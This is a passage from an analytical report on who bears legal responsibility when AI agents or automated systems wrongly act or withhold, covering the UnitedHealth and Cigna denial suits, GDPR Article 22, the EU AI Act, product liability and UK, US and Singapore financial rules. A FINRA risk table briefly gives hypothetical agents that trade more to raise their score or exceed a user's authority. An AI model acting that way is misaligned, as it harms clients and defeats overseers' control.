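In Quoine, Mance raised a related doubt about whether the exchange had even apparent authority to sell most of the bitcoin its software sold for customers, because that bitcoin wasn't in their accounts. The parties didn't explore the point.

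A software supplier, unlike its software, can be a legal agent. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening software. The applicant alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their usual task of rejecting candidates. The ruling came early in the case and rested on employment discrimination statutes, so it doesn't make every developer liable for a refused refund. But it shows how someone harmed by a mistaken hold might sue the developer as well as the deployer.

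Better Markets expects courts to move toward something close to strict liability for deployers, where a company pays for harm its agent causes even if the company was careful. That could happen, especially after a large loss, but the cases don't establish it yet. Moffatt had to prove carelessness, and B2C2 won because Quoine broke a contract.

None of the four main disputes divides responsibility between an independent developer and a deployer. Quoine and B2C2 each ran their own software, Cigna allegedly developed its own system, and UnitedHealth owns the company that built the tool in dispute. The tribunal in the Air Canada case didn't consider who had built the airline's chatbot.

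### UnitedHealth: a prediction that allegedly ended care

The suits against the health insurers claim that they wrongly withheld coverage. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023 and hopes to represent other patients in a class action.

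The suit is about nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with records of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. It only makes a prediction, so it isn't an agent. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to end coverage in place of doctors' judgment. The company replies that medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

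Potter traces the widely reported 90% error rate for nH Predict to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If 10,000 patients had received denials, 20 would have appealed and 18 would have won. The error rate among the other 9,980 denials could be much lower, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, or it could be just as high. The low appeal rate is itself a serious problem, because it means almost nobody checks whether the denials are wrong.

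The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the seven state-law claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. Patients must normally finish the official appeals process before suing, but the judge waived that requirement because further appeals would have been futile. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing survived. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the court can decide whether the company kept that promise without having to apply the state rules that the Medicare Act overrides.

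The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians. UnitedHealth must also disclose the savings it expected, how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI Review Board did. These records should help show how much freedom reviewers had. Potter reports that the subsidiary's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, reviewers were formally allowed to disagree with the tool but had a strong reason not to.

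The order does not require UnitedHealth to produce the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, so Better Markets goes too far in describing it as an order to open up the algorithm. The judge also left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions at all. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes the order as a sign that such suits are gaining traction. That is true of access to evidence, but the order doesn't show that the patients will win.

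In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota postponed the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August, the two sides were disputing how to measure the loss. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes one measure, a "price premium", as the extra amount that members paid for insurance because of the alleged misconduct. On that theory, members who never needed rehabilitation could also have a claim, because they too paid for a promise of human judgment. This measure would make the promise expensive to break, but it wouldn't account for what a patient lost by leaving rehabilitation too early.

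### Cigna: the doctor who pushes the button

The suit against Cigna alleges that its human check existed in name only. Cigna's PxDx system compares claims with preset criteria, and doctors then deny in batches those that don't match. According to the complaint, doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That would come to about 100 hours of review. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Nothing in the description suggests that PxDx uses a language model.

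Cigna argued that doctors' use of the system fulfilled its promise that a medical director would decide. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument. The judge found that the plan's own wording doesn't allow an algorithm to make the decision while a medical director only "pushes the button". The judge also reasoned that a doctor who allegedly spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the system at all.

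This is the clearest judicial statement so far about people who approve decisions in name only. The court treated a required human check as a promise about who makes the decision, so a signature isn't enough. But at this stage the court has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. It didn't find that Cigna's doctors approved decisions in name only, and it set no minimum review time. A doctor might properly reject a duplicate bill in seconds, but needs the relevant records to decide whether a patient requires treatment.

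The judge let two claims continue. One is for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of a benefit plan's administrator to act in members' interests and follow the plan. The other is under California's unfair competition law and is based on a state rule about who may deny care. The judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' more direct claim for unpaid benefits because they quoted no specific plan terms in their complaint that entitled them to the treatment.

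Three of the six also lost the two surviving claims because they couldn't show that PxDx had handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that patients denied through PxDx receive a separate letter, and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. The three suspected, without evidence, that Cigna didn't always disclose its use of the system. Patients can't see an insurer's internal records, so requiring every denial to state whether software recommended or made it would help them challenge wrong denials.

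By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to certify a class. The trial was set for November 2027 under the existing schedule. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and Humana faces a class action over nH Predict.

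### Whether courts treat wrong holds differently

| Case | Alleged error | What decided the claim, or will | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | False advice | Whether the customer reasonably relied on a careless statement | Customer won C$812.02 after 15 months |
| Quoine | Trades at 250 times the market rate | Whether the exchange could cancel them | B2C2 won on breach of contract after almost three years |
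| UnitedHealth | Care ended too early | Whether the insurer broke its promise about who decides | No decision on liability by late September 2026 |
| Cigna | Claims denied in batches | Whether a doctor made the decision the plan required | No decision on liability by late August 2026 |

These courts haven't announced a separate rule for wrong holds, and two of the differences in the table have other causes. Moffatt was a small claim decided on written evidence, whereas the insurance suits are attempted class actions governed by complicated federal law. But wrong holds are often harder to prove. Someone harmed by a wrong action can usually point to a payment, a trade or a false statement, while someone harmed by a refusal must also show that the company owed them what it refused. The direct claim against Cigna failed on that point.

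As a result, the surviving insurance claims focus on how the companies made their decisions. If the plaintiffs win, Cigna might have to change its review process but not pay for any particular treatment. A doctor who reads the whole file could still deny the same claim. The California court noted that patients can sometimes ask for a new decision under the correct standard, but these plaintiffs hadn't requested one. For a patient who still needs care, a quick new decision would be more useful than damages years later.

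Relying on contracts also gives companies a reason not to promise human review. An insurer that can be sued for breaking a promise that physicians decide may stop making that promise. Laws that require a clinician's decision can prevent this, but outside medicine a customer may have no such protection. A company that advertises human review of frozen accounts could be in breach if its staff approve every freeze without reviewing it, while a competitor that promises nothing might face no contract claim for doing the same.

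Wrongful holds on small sums may never reach a court. Moffatt's tribunal fees alone were C$125, which the airline had to repay only because Moffatt won. Few customers would risk that over a refused $20 refund, even if an AI agent had wrongly refused thousands of others. A class action can combine such claims, but first someone has to notice the pattern, and the company's terms may require individual arbitration.

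Both insurance suits could also settle before trial. A settlement might pay patients sooner, but it would set no precedent and could leave undecided whether the doctors or the software made the decisions. The doctors who signed the denials aren't defendants in either suit. So far, the patients are trying to hold the companies responsible for the review process, so the doctors haven't become moral crumple zones in court.

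## Consumer, data protection and product liability law across the three sectors

The insurance suits depend on what each company promised its members, but consumer, data protection and product liability laws apply to shops, banks and clinics regardless of what they promised. Legislators wrote many of these laws before AI agents existed, so each covers only some of an agent's errors.

Suppose a customer pays $40 a month for broadband and $10 for a film channel, with 14 months left on the contract. The customer asks the company's support agent to drop the film channel, and the agent cancels the broadband as well. By the time the customer notices, the old price is no longer available and the same broadband costs $52. The mistake costs the customer $168 over the 14 months and leaves them without a connection for a few days.

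### Consumer law and the company's own agent

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law and would treat the cancellation as if an employee had made it. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) applies the same principle when another firm designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the guidance isn't legally binding, but the statutes behind it are.

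The guidance tells businesses to keep "a human in the loop", but its examples don't call for a person to approve every decision. For refunds, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's conversations with customers, and the business should quickly correct the agent's instructions if it finds a problem. The cost rule supports this approach for small refunds. A cancellation needs a check before it takes effect, such as a message listing exactly what will end and asking the customer to confirm, because a review a week later would be too late for a customer who had already lost their broadband.

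The CMA also covers cases where an agent wrongly withholds something from a customer. In one of its examples, an agent overlooks a shop's extended returns period when deciding who can have a refund. The CMA warns against making it difficult for customers to exercise their rights.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken a narrower approach. In its contribution to the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), it described its AI policy as targeted enforcement without burdensome regulation. In *Prepared Remarks for “Advertising Day on the Hill”* (2026), Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, similarly preferred enforcing existing statutes to "novel applications of the law". He was discussing the bureau's work in general and noted that these were his personal views.

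One of those statutes, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires sellers of online subscriptions to give customers a simple way to stop recurring charges. The FTC used it against Amazon, alleging that canceling Prime took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, while joining took one or two clicks. Phone staff could cancel a subscription themselves, but Amazon required them to send callers to the online process. Amazon settled in September 2025 for up to $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty.

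An agent that has no cancellation tool and sends customers elsewhere would put them in much the same position as those callers. Withholding a tool is usually a reliable way to prevent wrong actions, but here it could unlawfully obstruct customers who want to cancel. Asking customers once to confirm avoids both wrong cancellations and unlawful obstruction.

The statute is less useful to the broadband customer, who complains of losing a service rather than being unable to cancel one. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury, but it's unlikely to pursue a single mistaken cancellation. The customer would probably have to rely on the contract or state law.

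The FTC also polices what developers claim about their agents. It sued Air AI, which had advertised that its conversational AI could replace human customer service staff. The agency alleged that some buyers lost as much as $250,000. Under a 2026 settlement, Air AI and its owners may no longer market business opportunities or make false claims about what they sell. The case protects deployers from exaggerated marketing, but it sets no standard for how often an agent may be wrong.

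In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' output to serve undisclosed ideological goals. Ordinary errors and hallucinations would not automatically break the law, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law*. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* describes a broader theory that also covers other undisclosed objectives users wouldn't expect. Under that theory, a company that secretly told its agent to talk customers out of refunds might break the law, whereas one whose agent misread a cancellation would not.

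The proposal also argues that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws. The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the FTC lacks the power to override state laws that Congress has left in place.

Utah's 2024 AI act established that consumer protection law still applies when a business uses AI. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a 2025 act extended that law to require disclosure in consumer transactions and confirmed liability for violations involving AI. A company therefore can't defend a deceptive statement by saying that generative AI made it.

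PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. Neither state's law makes a company liable for every error. In California, a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

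### When the customer sends an agent

The customer might instead ask a personal agent to drop the film channel. The CMA works on such agents with the UK regulators for finance (the FCA), data protection (the ICO) and communications (Ofcom) through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect of firms launching these products. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

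Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK eight days later. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said suppliers must let customers easily control how much an agent does on its own and explain what each setting changes. It also said suppliers' terms must not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms after talks with the CMA, which did not publish the details.

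The CMA also advised customers to check their permissions and approvals when they sign up and regularly afterwards. This is sensible, but many people will never do it, so developers should choose cautious defaults for cancellations and payments. According to the law firm Wiggin, an earlier DRCF paper suggested asking users to renew their consent during a task. This would help when an agent has been working for days, as long as the requests are rare enough that people read them.

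It is still unclear who pays the $168 if Muse misunderstands the request. Wiggin describes liability as a central question in the DRCF's paper. The broadband company could fairly argue that it carried out an instruction from its customer's own agent, so the customer's best claim might be against Meta. Regulated financial firms are less able to make such arguments about their own systems, because the FCA holds them responsible even when a third party supplies the AI (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

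A company may also refuse to deal with a customer's agent. In March, a US court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into users' Amazon accounts because Amazon had not authorised it, even though the users had. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit appeals court. PYMNTS reports a concern that such a veto could restrict consumer choice. A veto could also let a subscription business block agents trying to cancel a customer's subscription, in which case the business would be wrongly holding up the customer's request.

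### Data protection and the right to a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring a human check in all three sectors. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

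When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data usually need explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, so a clinic can't assume that the contract exception covers an agent's prescription renewals.

European data protection authorities give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect, so the broadband decision probably falls under Article 22, while a $5 goodwill credit probably does not. The company might argue that automation was necessary for the contract, but saving staff time isn't enough to show necessity. Even if the argument succeeded, the customer could ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The same right helps with wrong holds, such as an automated refusal of credit, although it doesn't guarantee an answer before the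 rent is due.

#### When a score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited companies' ability to avoid Article 22 by having software recommend and a person decide. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score predicting whether a loan applicant would repay, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision and that it had only supplied information.

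The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. They reasoned that otherwise nobody would have had to explain the result properly, because the credit agency would have been outside the rule and the bank wouldn't have known how the agency had calculated the score.

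The ruling matters for agents that recommend an action to a human approver. If a lender's staff almost always follow a supplier's recommendation to refuse, the recommendation may count as the decision, and the supplier may have duties to the applicant. A high rate of agreement alone isn't enough to establish this. It matters more whether staff would have changed a wrong recommendation, which a deployer can test by planting errors.

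#### What the person has to do

Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary and an approval button is unlikely to meet that standard.

An Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar test to Uber in 2023. Uber's software had flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and the company had closed their accounts. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The drivers had never spoken with those employees. A bank that freezes accounts after a fraud alert should expect the same questions about its reviewers.

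The company must also be able to explain the decision. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the Court of Justice held that people can ask which procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. A company that uses an agent therefore needs to keep the customer's message, the policy the agent used and the action it took, because an explanation the model generates afterwards may not match what happened.

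Unlike some of the other laws, the GDPR also allows claims for financial loss. The broadband customer could seek the $168, but would have to show that the company broke the regulation and that the violation caused the loss, not just that the decision was bad.

#### The UK's looser rule

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now make most of their significant decisions about people by software alone, without meeting one of Article 22's three exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health records.

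The act defines a decision as solely automated when it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so the standard may become more precise. For an ordinary refund or cancellation, the reform moves the human check from before the decision to after it. This suits actions the company can reverse, but when a customer loses a price that is no longer offered, the right to contest the decision helps little unless the company restores that price.

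### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to uses that it lists as high-risk. A support agent that issues refunds or cancels broadband normally isn't on that list. Still, since August 2026 its developer has had to design it so that customers know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The high-risk rules were due to start in the same month for most of the uses below, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them.

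| Sector | Use of AI | High-risk under the Act? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Refunds, cancellations, complaints | Normally no | Disclosure duty since 2 August 2026 |
| Finance | Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Finance | Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the credit category | None |
| Finance | Pricing life or health insurance for a person | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
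| Medicine | Emergency triage of patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medicine | Deciding eligibility for public healthcare | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medicine | Medical devices that need an outside safety assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk list has some odd gaps. It covers an agent that refuses someone a loan, but may not cover one that freezes the same person's account on suspicion of fraud. The insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing, so it may also leave out a private insurer's tool for refusing claims. Account freezes and claim refusals are common ways to wrongly withhold people's money, and Article 22 of the GDPR may protect people better in these cases.

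The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

The Act doesn't require approval of each credit decision or triage result. This seems deliberate, because it does require two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. For other uses, a deployer has to work out whether oversight means approving each output, checking a sample or being able to stop the system.

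The Act also requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not prevent this bias, since even physicians trained to use AI did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The claimant must show that a product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern earlier products, though a later update can change an agent so much that it counts as a new product.

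Software is a product under the directive, including AI that customers use over the internet. The main defendant is the manufacturer, which for an agent usually means the developer. A company that builds an agent for its own use is also a manufacturer, as is one that substantially modifies somebody else's agent outside the original developer's control. It is unclear how far a deployer can rewrite an agent's instructions before the changes count as a substantial modification. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, and sometimes a distributor or online platform.

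Patients would often find it too hard to prove that a language model was defective, so the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, its causal link to the harm, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, which gives it another reason to keep good records.

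A developer can't avoid liability by proving that the agent was safe when it was sold if a later update under the developer's control introduced the defect. Failing to supply a necessary safety update can also create liability. These rules suit agents because their models may change several times while a clinic is using them.

The directive only compensates some kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
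- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes

The directive doesn't cover financial loss that doesn't follow from one of these, or discrimination and breaches of privacy by themselves. The broadband customer therefore can't use it to recover the $168. If the cancelled package had included online storage and the agent's error had permanently erased the family's photographs, the customer might have a claim for that loss. If the broadband had connected an emergency alarm and nobody had responded to a fall, the injury could also qualify, but the customer would still need to link it to a defect in the agent.

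The division leaves most mistakes in customer service and finance uncovered, because a wrong payment, a bad trade or a frozen account usually causes only financial loss. In medicine, wrongly renewing or withholding a prescription can injure a patient. Under the directive, a product meant to prevent harm can be defective if it fails to do so, so a monitoring agent that fails to pass on a dangerous heart rate could be defective.

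People with financial losses have to claim under contract law, national negligence law or another statute. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Contracts between customer, deployer and developer

In the United States, the broadband company can't deny responsibility for the cancellation on the grounds that no employee saw it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, completed in 1999 and adopted by every state except New York, recognises "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person's review. The act lets these programs form contracts even if nobody knows about the particular transaction, and attributes what they do to the people or companies using them.

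Under the same act, a customer who makes a mistake, such as typing the wrong account number, can undo the transaction if the agent gave no chance to correct it. The customer must report the mistake promptly and return or give up anything received. The company can't remove this right in its terms. A confirmation screen therefore protects the company as well as the customer. The rule covers the customer's own mistakes, so a customer whose clear request the agent misread would rely on ordinary contract law.

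A deployer that compensates a customer often can't recover the money from the developer, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026). Suppliers typically provide agents "as is", without promising that they are accurate or suitable. They usually promise to cover third-party claims only on matters such as copyright. Their contracts also tend to exclude lost profits and indirect losses, and to cap liability for other losses at the fees the deployer has paid.

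Suppose the agent makes the broadband mistake with 5,000 customers before anybody notices. At $168 each, the customers lose $840,000 in total. If the deployer has paid the developer $60,000 in fees and the contract caps liability at that amount, the deployer bears at least $780,000. It may bear the full $840,000 if the contract classes the payments to customers as indirect loss.

A large buyer may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap, but a small shop buying a standard product probably can't. Clifford Chance also recommends access to logs, the right to suspend the agent and the supplier's help with investigations. These rights may help a small deployer more than a slightly higher cap would, because it could then stop a mistake after, say, 50 customers and explain what happened.

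Contracts of this kind only divide the loss between the businesses. They "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to the analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that PYMNTS describes. A developer also cannot use its terms to exclude an injured person's claim under the Product Liability Directive.

### Insurance

Insurance may not cover these financial losses. Ordinary business liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so they would seldom pay for 5,000 lost broadband deals. Professional liability insurance is better suited to financial losses caused by poor service, but coverage depends on the policy's wording.

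Insurers have begun to exclude AI from liability policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions to general liability policies for harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to practically any use of AI. A clinic with such an exclusion could be uninsured for an agent's error even though the same error by a nurse would be covered. Utah avoids this in its medical pilots by requiring either insurance that expressly covers AI or self-insurance.

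In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling separate cover, through the start-up Armilla, for losses from underperforming AI tools. The policy pays when a tool's performance falls below what the insurer initially expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. An agent that has wrongly cancelled 1% of contracts since its first day might therefore never trigger a payment. Before buying such a policy, the broadband company would need to know its agent's error rate and check whether the insurer counts wrongful refusals as well as wrongful cancellations.

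## Financial rules: who is responsible and who bears a wrong payment

When an agent makes a mistake, a bank or broker can face lawsuits and uninsured losses, and a regulator can also fine the firm or penalise the managers in charge. Most firms have been cautious so far. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for trades, payments or approving customer outcomes, or planned to within a year.

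In the same survey, 94% of firms had company-wide rules or principles for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

### Brokers' agents in the United States

In a page on agents in its 2026 oversight report, FINRA (2025) names seven kinds of risk. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a person in the loop, how to track what the agent does, and how to restrict its actions. The table's examples and its matching of risks to controls are illustrations.

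| Risk that FINRA names | Example at a brokerage | Most relevant control |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without human approval | The agent sells a client's shares overnight | A person in the loop |
| Exceeding the user's authority | Told to rebalance one account, it trades in two | Restrictions on actions |
| Reasoning that is hard to trace | Nobody can explain why it sold | Tracking of actions and decisions |
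| Misuse of sensitive data | One client's holdings appear in another's email | Monitoring of data access |
| Lack of industry knowledge | It overlooks a restriction on selling new shares | An expert in the loop |
| Badly designed rewards | It trades too often because activity raises its score | Restrictions and tracking |
| Bias, invented facts and privacy failures | It misstates a fund's fees | Regular checks of its output |

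The report creates no new requirements, so a broker can't break a rule just by ignoring its suggestions. But FINRA's existing rules apply to agents as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. FINRA also expects written procedures for outsourced work, and it recommends checking the default settings of suppliers' tools. A supplier may set "always allow" as the default for an action that the broker would want someone to approve.

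An older rule, the Market Access Rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), already requires an action ceiling. Brokers that send orders directly to an exchange must have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look like mistakes. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million under the rule. A human approver could not have read those orders in time, but a limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped them.

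FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing an algorithmic trading strategy to register as securities traders. A broker that lets a language model design a strategy would still need to decide which employee is mainly responsible for the design.

None of the seven risks specifically concerns an agent that wrongly refuses or delays a client's order. For trades, however, FINRA Rule 5310 on best execution requires brokers to make every effort to execute an order fully and promptly if it can trade at the current market price. An agent that holds such an order for review while the price falls could therefore put the broker in breach.

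### Named managers and reasonable steps in the UK

The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes particular people responsible for each main part of a financial firm. Each senior manager needs the regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager personally, but it has to show that the manager failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent the breach, meaning the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. So a manager isn't automatically at fault when an AI agent makes a mistake.

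In 2018 the UK bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its IT supplier properly, including checking whether the supplier was ready. The case predates language-model agents, but it suggests that a manager at a bank that buys one could be in a similar position if they accept the developer's assurance that the agent is ready without testing it.

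In December 2025, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the regulator would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). She also mentioned the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) tested the existing rules against the five human roles described earlier, except that the "consultant" here is a person who decides after the AI makes a recommendation.

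| Human's role | Senior Managers Regime | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or collaborator | Works well | Works well |
| Consultant | Works well, but people may need to challenge the AI's output | Works well, with some questions about fair value |
| Approver | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder | Consent and understanding are harder to show |
| Observer | Human control is hard to prove | One-off consent may not be enough |

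No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the regime, but many wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps. Mills agreed that the regime still works while AI assists people, and recommended that the FCA clarify how it applies to more autonomous systems. Firms would have to show that they test agents in live use, detect when agents exceed their set limits, and respond.

The experiments on approvers support Mills's view that the difficulty starts before a system is fully autonomous. Results from tests with planted errors, together with a fixed daily limit on the agent, would be much better evidence of reasonable steps than a log of approvals.

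Personal penalties may also encourage too many human checks. Mills argues that such penalties discourage firms from putting growth above all else and treating fines as a business expense. But a manager who worries more about a fine for a wrong payment than about delays to customers could require approval for everything. The Consumer Duty should limit this, because a rent payment missed through delay is also a foreseeable harm. Managers should therefore keep evidence on actions wrongly held up as well as those wrongly taken.

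### What the FCA now expects

UK firms had welcomed the FCA's decision not to write special rules for AI, but found it hard to apply existing rules to new situations. A parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, talks with the industry and testing programmes.

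An analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) groups the examples under three headings: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) highlights the risk of depending too heavily on AI suppliers, which relates to all three headings. If a bank's only support agent fails, a customer with a frozen account may have nobody to contact, and the manager responsible may be unable to explain the failure without the supplier's help.

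Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples and be ready to show how they meet its expectations. A firm that repeats a published example of poor practice will find it harder to argue that its managers took reasonable steps, even though the examples aren't a separate rulebook for AI.

On 24 November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a statement aimed at technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Albu, regulated firms must understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create and which controls can manage those risks in real time, including under stress.

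The statement also covers agents that customers use to deal with their bank. The bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. It should also consider whether to accept payments from agents, and what it might owe if it does.

The firmest limit is on who may offer an agent. Developers whose agents make payments, arrange credit or give financial advice may need FCA authorisation, even if they call themselves technology providers, and the FCA can intervene against unauthorised services. The approach is less specific within a regulated firm. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, but Albu's account of the FCA's statement mentions no fixed sum above which a person must approve a payment.

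This flexibility is sensible, because a £500 payment is routine for some customers and alarming for others. But it also means a cautious bank can easily block every payment from an agent. Similarly, Mills expects firms that can't tell who would bear a loss to ask the customer to confirm each step, which defeats the purpose of delegating the task.

### Singapore's checkpoints

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk management that describe the process in more detail and cover agents. Firms would list all their uses of AI and rate each by its potential impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stricter testing, monitoring and human oversight. Boards and senior managers would oversee the whole process.

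In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents, covering all industries. It recommends setting checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as a payment or another step that is hard to reverse. It also warns about automation bias and recommends auditing whether human oversight works.

Singapore's guidance would be easier for an engineer to turn into a checkpoint than the UK's "reasonable steps" standard. But the UK regime gives a named manager a stronger personal reason to make sure the checkpoint works, because it carries statutory penalties that Singapore's guidelines on individual accountability lack. Under the cost rule, a checkpoint before every payment would be excessive for small sums.

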